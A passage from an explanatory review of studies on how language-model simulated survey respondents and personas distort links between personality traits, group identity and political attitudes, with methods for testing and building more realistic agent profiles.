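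The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to play a "consumer" and always put the values last, just before the question. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Belief in false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found an even larger gap with different personas and questions in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*. They used two American surveys and one South Korean survey, with 1,571 respondents in total. Respondents had rated how much they believed false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. Language models received each respondent's demographics, attitudes, media habits and details of the people they talked to, then rated the same claims.

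The profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variance in people's answers, depending on the survey and the question, but between 58% and 87% in the simulated answers. Believing a claim and sharing it were also almost the same thing in the simulated answers. The two correlated at .42 in people who rated climate claims, and at about .96 in their simulated copies. Real people sometimes share a claim they don't believe because it is funny, or keep quiet about one they do believe.

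These figures probably overstate the problem for any single model, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before the analysis. Averaging removes much of the variation specific to each model and makes the rest easier to predict. But it wouldn't explain why the models relied on attitudes such as trust in science and almost ignored people's social contacts, even though those contacts helped predict the real answers. Like the European study, this one did not include Big Five scores.

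### Real trait scores, but no political questions

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 Chinese participants and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as each person, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They then plotted each correlation in the simulated answers against the same correlation in people. A slope of 1 would mean that the simulated and human correlations were equally strong overall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the slope was 1.42, so a correlation of .30 in people became roughly .43 in the simulation. Every model they tested had a slope above 1.

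One proposed explanation for the stronger correlations in simulated agents is that models behave like ideal participants who never misread a question or tick the wrong box. Without such random errors, correlations would be stronger even if the models exaggerated nothing about personality. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested this explanation in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, using 272 Taiwanese students and 14 small open models. After they corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39. Smaller models tended to make the links too weak, so exaggeration isn't inevitable.

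If a slope of 1.42 also applied to politics, the human correlation of −.145 between openness and conservatism would become about −.21. That would be a fairly mild distortion, and measurement error could account for much of it. But neither study used a questionnaire about politics, and models' training data also contains many descriptions of what liberals and conservatives are like.

Liu and colleagues found that the models with the steepest slopes were also the best at predicting individuals' scores. A researcher who picks the model that predicts individuals best may therefore pick the one that exaggerates correlations most.

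### Changing one's mind

Two studies gave simulated people real Big Five scores and asked them about current issues. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinions again. They also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant and read the same comments.

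When the prompt included the person's first opinion, five of the six models predicted the second one correctly on average, though they were often wrong about individuals. Their simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to predict the first opinion from demographics, traits and familiarity with the topic, all six failed. They produced too few strong opinions and too many neutral ones.

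No trait clearly predicted how people's opinions changed, but agreeableness did in the simulations with Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B. These two models may exaggerate the trait's influence, but the evidence is weak. With five traits and six models, there were 30 chances to find such a link, and one or two would pass the researchers' threshold by chance.

Pohl and colleagues also removed the trait scores from the prompts of three models and found no consistent loss of accuracy. This is weaker evidence that traits don't help than it seems, because they measured the average difference between simulated and real opinions, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. If trait scores helped a model predict that Anna is more sceptical than Ben, the average for the two could stay the same. Traits may also matter more for the opinions people already hold than for how they react to three comments.

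*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve open models were given the same task and prompted to play 341 of these people, using their demographics and Big Five scores.

The best model's first ratings correlated at .31 with those of the real people it simulated. Models that reason before answering disagreed with the statements far more than people did, perhaps because two thirds of the statements were false and the models rated whether they were true instead of answering as the person would. Every prompt included both personality traits and demographics, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

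Most of the models also conformed more than people did. In people, the gap between their own rating and the others' average correlated at .32 with how they revised their rating. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, and clearly higher in eight. This could affect any simulation of political debate, because if agents move towards their neighbours' opinions too readily, and the neighbours have different personalities, a realistic link between traits and opinions at the start will fade as the agents talk.

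### Right-wing roles and agreeableness

A model may also infer an agent's personality from its politics. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to pretend to support left-wing or right-wing economics and libertarian or authoritarian social policies. It then answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times in each role. The table shows its average scores as percentages.

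| Role | Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Libertarian left | 76.1 | 75.3 | 79.8 |
| Authoritarian left | 76.2 | 74.9 | 71.4 |
| Libertarian right | 59.0 | 67.6 | 23.0 |
| Authoritarian right | 68.8 | 75.0 | 25.5 |

In both right-wing roles, agreeableness fell by about 50 percentage points, or two thirds of its original value. Weber and colleagues think this reflects the human pattern, but only the direction is similar. The 2012 meta-analysis found a correlation of −.02 between agreeableness and conservatism, which implies that the more conservative half of a population is about 0.03 SD less agreeable than the other half. Openness is the trait most closely linked to conservatism in people, yet it fell much less. Conscientiousness, which is slightly higher in real conservatives, didn't rise.

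This is a severe distortion, but it comes from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. It also doesn't show what politics GPT-4 would have given a disagreeable agent if the prompt hadn't specified any. The model might portray right-wing people as disagreeable without portraying disagreeable people as right-wing.

### A million personas and a Democratic sweep

Many simulations have no real people to copy, so a language model invents the personas. At Columbia University, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to simulated elections. They used six open models to generate about a million personas of four kinds:

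| Persona | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data |
| Objective table | The same, plus details such as income and occupation chosen by the model |
| Subjective table | The same, plus details such as political views and hobbies written by the model |
| Descriptive | A free description that the model writes from the census facts |

The personas then voted in simulations of the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The votes of the census-based personas came closest to the real results. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona. In a simulation of the 2024 election where Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes, the Democratic candidate won every state.

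The drift extended beyond elections. Personas with more model-written text were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Their descriptions also became more positive in tone.

Some of these personas have Big Five scores. The paper's example is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who scores 4.2 for openness, 4.5 for conscientiousness, 3.8 for extraversion, 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.5 for neuroticism. The model also made him a liberal, a Democrat and an atheist who practises Mandarin and enjoys new restaurants. His openness may have influenced his vote, but he would very probably have voted Democratic without it.

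The design can't separate these influences because each step adds many details at once. The model may also have generated the high openness score and the liberal label together, to fit the same character. To isolate the traits, researchers would have to change or remove the five scores while keeping the rest of the persona fixed. They would also need versions without the political labels, because the labels could hide any effect of the traits.

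Unrealistically high openness could not produce such a sweep on its own if it affected votes only as strongly as the human correlation suggests. If every persona were a full SD too open, average conservatism would fall by 0.145 SD, and a state that really votes 65% Republican would still vote just under 60% Republican. For the Republicans to lose that state, the link between openness and voting would have to be much stronger, or there would have to be another source of bias, such as the invented party labels.

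Personas can shift a model's political answers even without a political label. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 200,000 short descriptions of people's roles, backgrounds and interests. The largest models' answers to a political questionnaire covered up to 49% of the possible range of positions, compared with 14% to 35% for the smallest models. The study didn't compare these answers with those of real people, so it can't show whether the shifts were too large.

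### Agents built on interviews

The most encouraging results come from agents given far more information about a real person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of opinions and behaviour.

Relative accuracy takes into account that people don't always repeat their own answers:

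relative accuracy = agent's match with the person / person's match with their own earlier answers

If people gave the same answer 80% of the time when asked again two weeks later, an agent that matched 68% of their answers would score 0.68/0.80 = 85%. This is a fair way to allow for human inconsistency, and the result suggests that agents can represent individuals much better when they know what those people have said about their lives.

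The figure doesn't show that the agents' opinions vary realistically. If 80% of people support one policy and 80% oppose another, an agent that always gives the majority answer will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the person it represents. People may also have mentioned their politics in the interviews. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that outsiders can't check how much the transcripts overlap with the survey questions because the data aren't public.

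Peng and colleagues ran a stricter test with agents built from questionnaires. Each agent had one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including a full Big Five questionnaire. The people and their agents then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | .748 | .20 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | .746 | .15 |
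| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
| Random answers, no language model | .629 | .00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. The correlation is more informative because it measures how well the agents' answers rank people on each question. Adding about 486 answers, which included a lot of information about personality, raised the correlation only from .15 to .20. The correlation was lower than average on political questions. In 154 of the 164 cases, the agents' answers varied less than people's.

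Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. An agent can score well on that measure by giving popular answers. The correlation across people is the relevant one for personality and politics, because it shows whether a conservative person's agent is more conservative than other agents.

The two results aren't comparable enough to show that interview agents are better than questionnaire agents, though they may be, since two hours of conversation can reveal things that fixed questions miss. Even a very accurate interview agent would be little evidence that trait scores predict political attitudes, because it might predict someone's vote from a story about their union or church without using their openness score.

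### The missing test of traits and attitudes

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that measures the correlation between Big Five traits and political attitudes both in people and in simulated copies of them. The closest work on politics compares how attitudes correlate with one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict fairly well which attitudes go together, but that their simulated respondents don't reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey. A purely statistical model that draws correlated answers did as well as the best simulated respondents.

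The missing test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a survey in which the same people answered a long Big Five questionnaire and separate questions about social and economic policy. They would give a language model each person's trait scores, without any political information, and ask it the policy questions in separate conversations. Then they would fit the same equation to both groups:

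conservatism = slope × openness + individual difference

Both measures should be in the human SDs, for the simulated people as well. Otherwise the correlation alone could mislead, as these invented results show:

| Simulated population | Slope | SD of individual differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | −0.145 | 0.99 | −.145 |
| Gives the best guess for each openness score | −0.145 | 0 | −1 |
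| Has Gemini's distortions from the European study | −0.26 | 0.56 | −.42 |
| Has about half the human slope and half the variety | −0.07 | 0.48 | −.14 |

The third row shows what would happen if openness had the same problems as the European personas, with differences between profiles 1.8 times too large and individual differences only 56% as large as in people. The correlation would be almost three times as strong as in people. In the last row, the correlation is nearly right, but the agents' opinions vary only half as much as they should.

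A sample of 2,000 people would be large enough to distinguish a true correlation of −.145 from a simulated correlation of −.42, because the estimate would usually fall between about −.19 and −.10. Researchers should also ask some participants the political questions twice, to find out how much of any difference comes from random error in people's answers.

Researchers could add two versions of the prompt. One would leave out openness items with political content, in case the model is only repeating them. The other would include how closely the simulated person follows politics, to see whether the slope for economic attitudes changes direction as it does among Americans.

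## What happens when simulated groups are given trait profiles

Liberals score slightly higher on openness than conservatives on average, at least in Western countries. Describing every simulated liberal as "open" and every simulated conservative as "closed" turns this small difference into a complete separation, which can then reappear in the results and be mistaken for a finding. Language models also add stereotypes that are not in the prompt.

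### Wrong averages, exaggerated gaps and missing variety

A simulated group can have the wrong average, for example because all its members are too agreeable. Its members can also be too alike, even if their average is right. And the gap between two simulated groups can be too large.

Suppose that the pooled correlation of .145 between openness and ideology describes the gap between two political camps of equal size. To convert a correlation into Cohen's d, one calculates

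d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.29 / 0.99 = 0.29

If both camps follow bell curves with the same SD, the share of the two curves that overlaps is

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a d of 0.29, the overlap is 88%. (This is slightly generous to the stereotype. If ideology is a continuous scale and one splits people at the median, d is 0.23 and the overlap is 91%.)

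The table compares these camps with four faulty simulations of them. Openness is in SDs from the real population's average.

| Simulation | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | SD within each camp | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like real people | 0.145 | −0.145 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 88% |
| Wrong average | 1.145 | 0.855 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 88% |
| Exaggerated gap | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 32% |
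| Too little variety | 0.145 | −0.145 | 0.145 | 2 | 32% |
| Labels only | "High" | "Low" | 0 | – | None |

Raising everyone's openness by one SD doesn't change d, so comparing the camps would not reveal the error. The error still matters for any behaviour with a threshold. If agents try something new only when their openness is more than one SD above the original mean, the share who do rises from 16% to 50%.

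An exaggerated gap between group averages can produce the same d as too little variation within the groups, so modellers need to check the averages and SDs separately. When agents are given only labels, every liberal is more open than every conservative. The same is true of the committed voters in *NPCs Vote!*.

### How a trait profile becomes polarisation

In many models of opinion, agents listen only to others who are similar enough. Suppose two agents can talk if their openness differs by less than one within-camp standard deviation, and that talking brings their opinions closer together. The table shows how many randomly chosen pairs can talk.

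| Gap in openness | Pairs from the same camp | Pairs from different camps |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.29 | 52% | 51% |
| d = 2 | 52% | 22% |
| "High" and "low" only | 100% | 0% |

Political camp makes almost no difference to who can talk to whom with the realistic gap, but with labels alone, no conversation crosses between camps, so each camp can settle on its own opinion. These echo chambers exist before the first conversation, and a modeller can detect them by counting the pairs that can talk at the start. Without that check, the modeller might wrongly report that personality differences drive people into echo chambers.

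Exaggerations can also multiply. If opinions on a new issue correlate at .145 with openness and don't otherwise depend on political camp, real camps that differ by 0.29 SD in openness would differ by 0.29 × 0.145 = 0.04 SD in opinion. Simulated camps that differ by 2 SD in openness would differ by 2 × 0.145 = 0.29 SD in opinion, or by 0.58 SD if the language model also doubles the effect of openness on opinions.

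The Carnegie Mellon simulation of Americans and Canadians has a gap of this kind in its moral values, which Marigliano and colleagues assigned from political leaning using a lookup table. Left-wing personas averaged 0.31 on sanctity, a concern with purity and the sacred, while right-wing personas averaged 0.86. This is a d of 4.22, which implies that the two groups' scores overlap by between 3% and 4%.

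They present the gap as a check that the program works, not as a finding about people. They also suggest that language models may overemphasise strong moral cues, because the simulated posts about the abortion ruling were slightly more emotionally polarised than real Facebook reactions. The lookup table may be partly responsible, since it made those cues very strong. But extreme inputs don't always have this effect, as Facebook reactions to Covid vaccines were more polarised than the simulated ones.

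### Simulated Canadians and Americans

The trait scores in the same simulation have the opposite problem. The differences between groups are tiny, but Marigliano and colleagues interpret them as meaningful. They drew each persona's traits from bell curves for its country and then compared the averages with a human benchmark:

| Trait | Simulated Americans | Simulated Canadians | Simulated gap | Gap in the benchmark |
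|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .492 | .485 | −.007 | −.013 |
| Conscientiousness | .495 | .486 | −.009 | −.010 |
| Extraversion | .493 | .490 | −.003 | −.017 |
| Agreeableness | .500 | .501 | +.001 | −.009 |
| Neuroticism | .486 | .502 | +.016 | +.006 |

The benchmark figures match the national averages from Schmitt and colleagues, divided by 100. Those averages use a scale defined so that Americans have a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. On the simulation's scale from 0 to 1, an SD is therefore about 0.10, and a gap of 0.01 is a tenth of an SD.

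If the personas vary as much as the people in the benchmark, the 95% margin of error for a gap between 270 Canadians and 267 Americans is

1.96 × 0.10 × √(1/270 + 1/267) = 0.017

All five simulated gaps are within this margin, although neuroticism only just is. Chance alone could easily have produced most of them.

Marigliano and colleagues write that Canadian personas were slightly more agreeable and less open than American ones, "reflecting cultural values emphasizing modesty and cooperation". The gap in agreeableness is only 0.01 SD, and in the benchmark Canadians are slightly less agreeable than Americans. If a program drew samples of the same size from the benchmark's averages, Canadians would come out as more agreeable about one time in six by chance. The data therefore don't support the cultural explanation, which repeats a popular stereotype of Canadians as agreeable.

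The benchmark is based on 1,039 Canadian and 2,793 American college students who volunteered, so it may not represent adults in either country. A simulation would need about 2,100 personas per country to have an 80% chance of detecting the benchmark's gap in agreeableness between the two countries. Marigliano and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium to large differences in emotional responses, which are much easier to detect.

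The paper also describes the differences between institutions as following "logical patterns". Personas in government had the highest openness (.504), those at universities the lowest conscientiousness (.479), and those in industry the highest agreeableness (.508). But the formula for drawing traits includes a persona's country and not its institution, so these patterns have no basis in how the traits were assigned.

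The numbers look like chance too. Each of the six types of institution has about 90 personas, which gives its average a margin of error of about 0.02. The three averages differ from those of all personas by 0.008 to 0.016. With six groups of this size and no real differences, one would expect the highest average to be about 0.013 above the overall one. (The openness figure for government may combine two types of institution. Its margin would then be about 0.015, and the result would be borderline.)

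The results for age and sex are just as weak. Openness rose slightly with age in the simulation (a correlation of .089, with a margin of error of .085), whereas in real data older adults tend to be less open than students. Differences between the sexes were below 0.010, so the simulation leaves out women's higher average neuroticism and agreeableness, which are among the better-measured group differences. Marigliano and colleagues take these small differences as a sign of consistent calibration, and they find meaning in differences that are probably noise.

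This table is in an appendix, and the main results about emotions don't depend on it. Marigliano and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may reflect biases in the training data and the prompts, that they tested only a few events, and that the system captures average emotions better than variety within groups. Older and very conservative personas varied too little. The researchers conclude that simulated personas should not replace human subjects.

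### Stereotypes that language models supply

A language model given only a personality profile may invent the person's other characteristics. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each. The questionnaire was a 24-item version of Eysenck's, which measures extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism instead of the Big Five. GPT-4o had generated the answers in an earlier study.

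They then altered the answers to give every questionnaire the maximum neuroticism or psychoticism score, and asked for new descriptions. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Share of personas | Original answers | Maximum neuroticism | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 29% | 40% | 89% |
| Politically progressive | 35% | 48% | 98% |
| Politically conservative | 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 0% |
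| White | 99% | 99% | 90% |

With the original answers, only about one persona in a thousand was conservative. A modeller who lets GPT-4o choose its personas' politics this way gets a simulated electorate with almost no right wing, whatever traits the personas have.

Real people high in psychoticism also tend to be more liberal, but only slightly, whereas almost every such GPT-4o persona was progressive. Psychoticism includes tough-mindedness and impulsivity, and Amidei and colleagues worry that linking it so strongly to non-binary people could make their identity look like a disorder. The link did not appear in GPT-3.5, which made fewer than 1% of its personas non-binary with or without the change, although its share of progressives rose from 16% to 39%.

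Models can also assign personality traits based on a group, as GPT-4 did when it made its right-wing roles very disagreeable.

Group labels also affect opinions and language. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models with 3,200 Americans, using 16 identities based on race, sex, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. This let the researchers test whether a model playing, say, a blind person sounded more like blind people or like sighted people imitating them.

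The models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the answers of its own members. This was particularly common for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but it also happened with white people when the question was what it is like to belong to one's group. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Simulated women and members of Generation Z also often sounded like outsiders' imitations on political questions. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive, there was no clear effect.

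Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write about ordinary subjects, so text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. The models also learn to produce likely continuations, which favours a group's most typical answer. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five possible positions, and the answers for nearly every group varied less than those of real people.

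More randomness didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers contained as many different words as people's, but only because they had become partly incoherent, and they still varied less in meaning than people's. Using names such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" made the portrayals of Black people more like Black people's own answers. The effect was smaller for white people.

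The experiments date from mid-2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as developers train models the same way, but they make no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it.

Another project from 2023, CoMPosT, studied caricature in simulations. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) summarises such work as showing that models can overemphasise a group's stereotypical characteristics at the expense of realistic variety. A caricature can therefore be an exaggeration of a real difference between groups.

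### Every Black voter for Harris

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) had GPT-4.1 vote in the 2024 presidential election as 1,000 personas from each of nine American states. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, with no trait scores.

GPT-4.1 predicted the winner correctly in eight of nine states. But every simulated Black voter chose Kamala Harris, compared with 83% of real Black voters. In California, 98.2% of simulated voters chose Harris and none chose Donald Trump, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Three quarters of simulated Native American voters chose third parties.

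A forecast can be right about the winner despite such errors because they can cancel out. Suppose a group making up 30% of a state's voters gives a candidate 83% support, and everyone else gives her 42%. She gets about 54% overall. If a simulation raises the first figure to 100% and lowers the second to 35%, she still gets about 54%, although the simulation makes both groups more uniform than they really are.

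GPT-4.1 may have given each persona its most likely vote. For Black voters, 83% of whom chose Harris, this would be right 83% of the time. Drawing each vote at random, with an 83% chance of Harris, would give the group a realistic mix of votes but match only 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of individuals. A method can therefore score better at predicting individuals by removing disagreement within groups.

More detailed personas didn't help. When another language model added information such as income and education, the simulated vote moved towards Harris in every state, and GPT-4.1 got only five of the nine winners right. Li and Yao also had personas with Big Five scores talk to one another. The introverts and extraverts spoke alike, and nearly everyone was optimistic, so the trait scores didn't add the variety they were meant to.

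### What partisans believe about each other

Real people also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier American surveys in which partisans overestimated their opponents' willingness to undermine democracy and exaggerated how extreme the other side's views of the two parties were.

A simulation of political conflict should include these false beliefs about opponents, because they may affect what people do. A modeller should add them to agents' views of their opponents, not to the opponents' own profiles. If Republican agents are given the traits that Democrats wrongly imagine Republicans have, the simulated Republicans will actually have those traits. A language model that has learned about a group mostly from outsiders could produce the same error without anyone intending it.

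Kang and colleagues tested whether simulated partisans would reproduce the false beliefs. One measure was how willing Democrats think Republicans are to undermine democracy, minus how willing Republicans think their own party is. Part of the comparison was:

| Respondents | Gap | Cohen's d | SD implied by the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o agents with expert-style reflections on each persona | 0.460 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
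| Qwen2-72B with long life stories | 0.381 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a list of demographic facts | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The gap between the two parties' average answers was almost exactly the same for the GPT-4o agents as for people, but the agents' answers varied only about half as much. The two parties' answers would therefore overlap by about 7%, compared with 35% in people. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this difference and judge the simulation successful.

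Language models that had not been tuned to be helpful assistants produced the life stories by answering a series of open interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Longer and more consistent stories brought the simulated answers closer to people's. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the stories, because the underlying models also differed. But the stories also usually did better than short demographic prompts within the same model.

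When given a list of demographic facts, Llama made the partisan gap far too small, so group labels don't always lead models to exaggerate it. None of these personas were based on Big Five scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether trait profiles would have improved the simulated partisans or made them worse.

### Who could be harmed

People whose views differ from their group's typical view are most at risk of being overlooked. A campaign that relied on the GPT-4.1 result would conclude that there was no point in speaking to Black voters who were undecided or opposed to Harris. In a state with a million Black voters who behaved like the national group, it would overlook 170,000 people.

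Polls are vulnerable to unnoticed errors because the people who commission them often want to know about small groups, where errors are hardest to notice. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared answers from two small open models with those of Americans in the World Values Survey. Adding eight demographic facts to the prompt did not clearly improve the answers overall and often made them worse. Answers to most questions changed little, but there were large distortions for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

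Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar pattern after four studies. Simulated samples reproduced the overall structure of partisan opinion on a few prominent questions, but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it says it tried to build the strongest simulation it could.

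Simulations used in policy can let outsiders speak for the people affected. Wang and colleagues give a precedent from disability research. Autistic people have often asked for accommodation and less stigma, but others have favoured the medical treatment that carers and relatives want. A ministry that tested a disability policy on simulated people could repeat this mistake while believing it had consulted the public.

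Targeted messages carry a different risk. *AURORA* (Marigliano and Carley, 2025), which describes the system the Carnegie Mellon simulation builds on, lists "strategic influence" among the uses of simulated populations. Someone who designs messages for a stereotyped population may frighten or flatter people on the basis of a personality they don't have. More realistic simulations would not remove the danger, because accurate profiles could make the messages better at manipulating people.

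### When group information helps

Leaving out all group differences would also be a mistake. Suppose that women average 0.4 SD higher than men on neuroticism, and that a health service wants to plan support for people more than 1.5 SD above the overall average. About 10% of women and 4% of men would be above that line, so women would make up more than two thirds of that group. A simulation that gave men and women the same average would put the share of women at half, and the service might plan the wrong support.

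A group profile describes the group's members poorly. In the same figures, nine in ten women are below the line, and the simulation should include them too.

Sex and age averages from the country in question are often sound enough for this purpose, while national averages usually aren't.

Wang and colleagues see a better case for simulated groups when the study is a pilot, when human participants would be too expensive, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They are most critical of asking a model what it is like to belong to a group, because the value of the answer depends on the respondent having lived as a member.

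If the aim is only to collect varied reactions to a product, prompts may not need group labels. In one set of tests, prompts with random personal details, personality types or even star signs produced responses at least as varied as prompts that specified race, sex, age or disability.

### Building and testing better profiles

The best remedy is to apply Huang and colleagues' method, which gives each agent one real person's complete answers, to a survey that measured party, age and sex as well as traits. The differences between groups and the variation within them would then both come from the data. Hu and colleagues' method of matching personas to people could serve the same purpose if the human sample included party and demographics.

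Without such a survey, a modeller can still give the two camps from the first example realistic scores:

openness = 0.145 × camp + 0.99 × individual draw

Here camp is 1 for liberals and −1 for conservatives, and each agent's individual draw comes from a standard normal distribution. This assumes that the pooled correlation applies to the population and that the camps are equal in size. The language model should then receive each agent's own score, because the label "open liberal" would omit how that agent differs from others in its camp.

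The modeller should compare the averages and standard deviations (SDs) of the agents' answers with human data. Rescaling the answers to match the human SD can correct the spread shown in a chart, but it doesn't give agents better reasons for disagreeing with their group. The results with long life stories suggest that giving agents richer individual histories is more promising.

To find out what the trait scores contribute, one can run the simulation with and without them, and with and without the group label:

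| Prompt | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| No label, no traits | The model's default answers |
| Label only | What the model associates with the group |
| Traits only | What the model associates with the traits |
| Label and traits | Whether the two together exaggerate the gap |

If the party label alone produces the gap seen between human Democrats and Republicans, adding typical trait profiles may count the same difference twice. Another useful test is to shuffle the trait scores among all agents, so that they no longer depend on party. If the groups still polarise just as much, the party profiles didn't cause the polarisation.

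The Carnegie Mellon study compared prompts with and without trait scores. Adding the scores raised a measure of consistency with the persona from .485 to .514. But the measure compares a post's emotions with emotions calculated from the same traits, and the prompt without scores already included those calculated emotions. The improvement shows that the model followed its instructions more closely, but not that it became more like real Canadians or Americans.

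Finally, modellers should report how much their results depend on the profiles. In the two-camp example, they could repeat the simulation with a d of 0, 0.29, 0.6 and 2, using several random draws for each. If the camps polarise only at a d of 2, the result depends on a gap about seven times the one in people.
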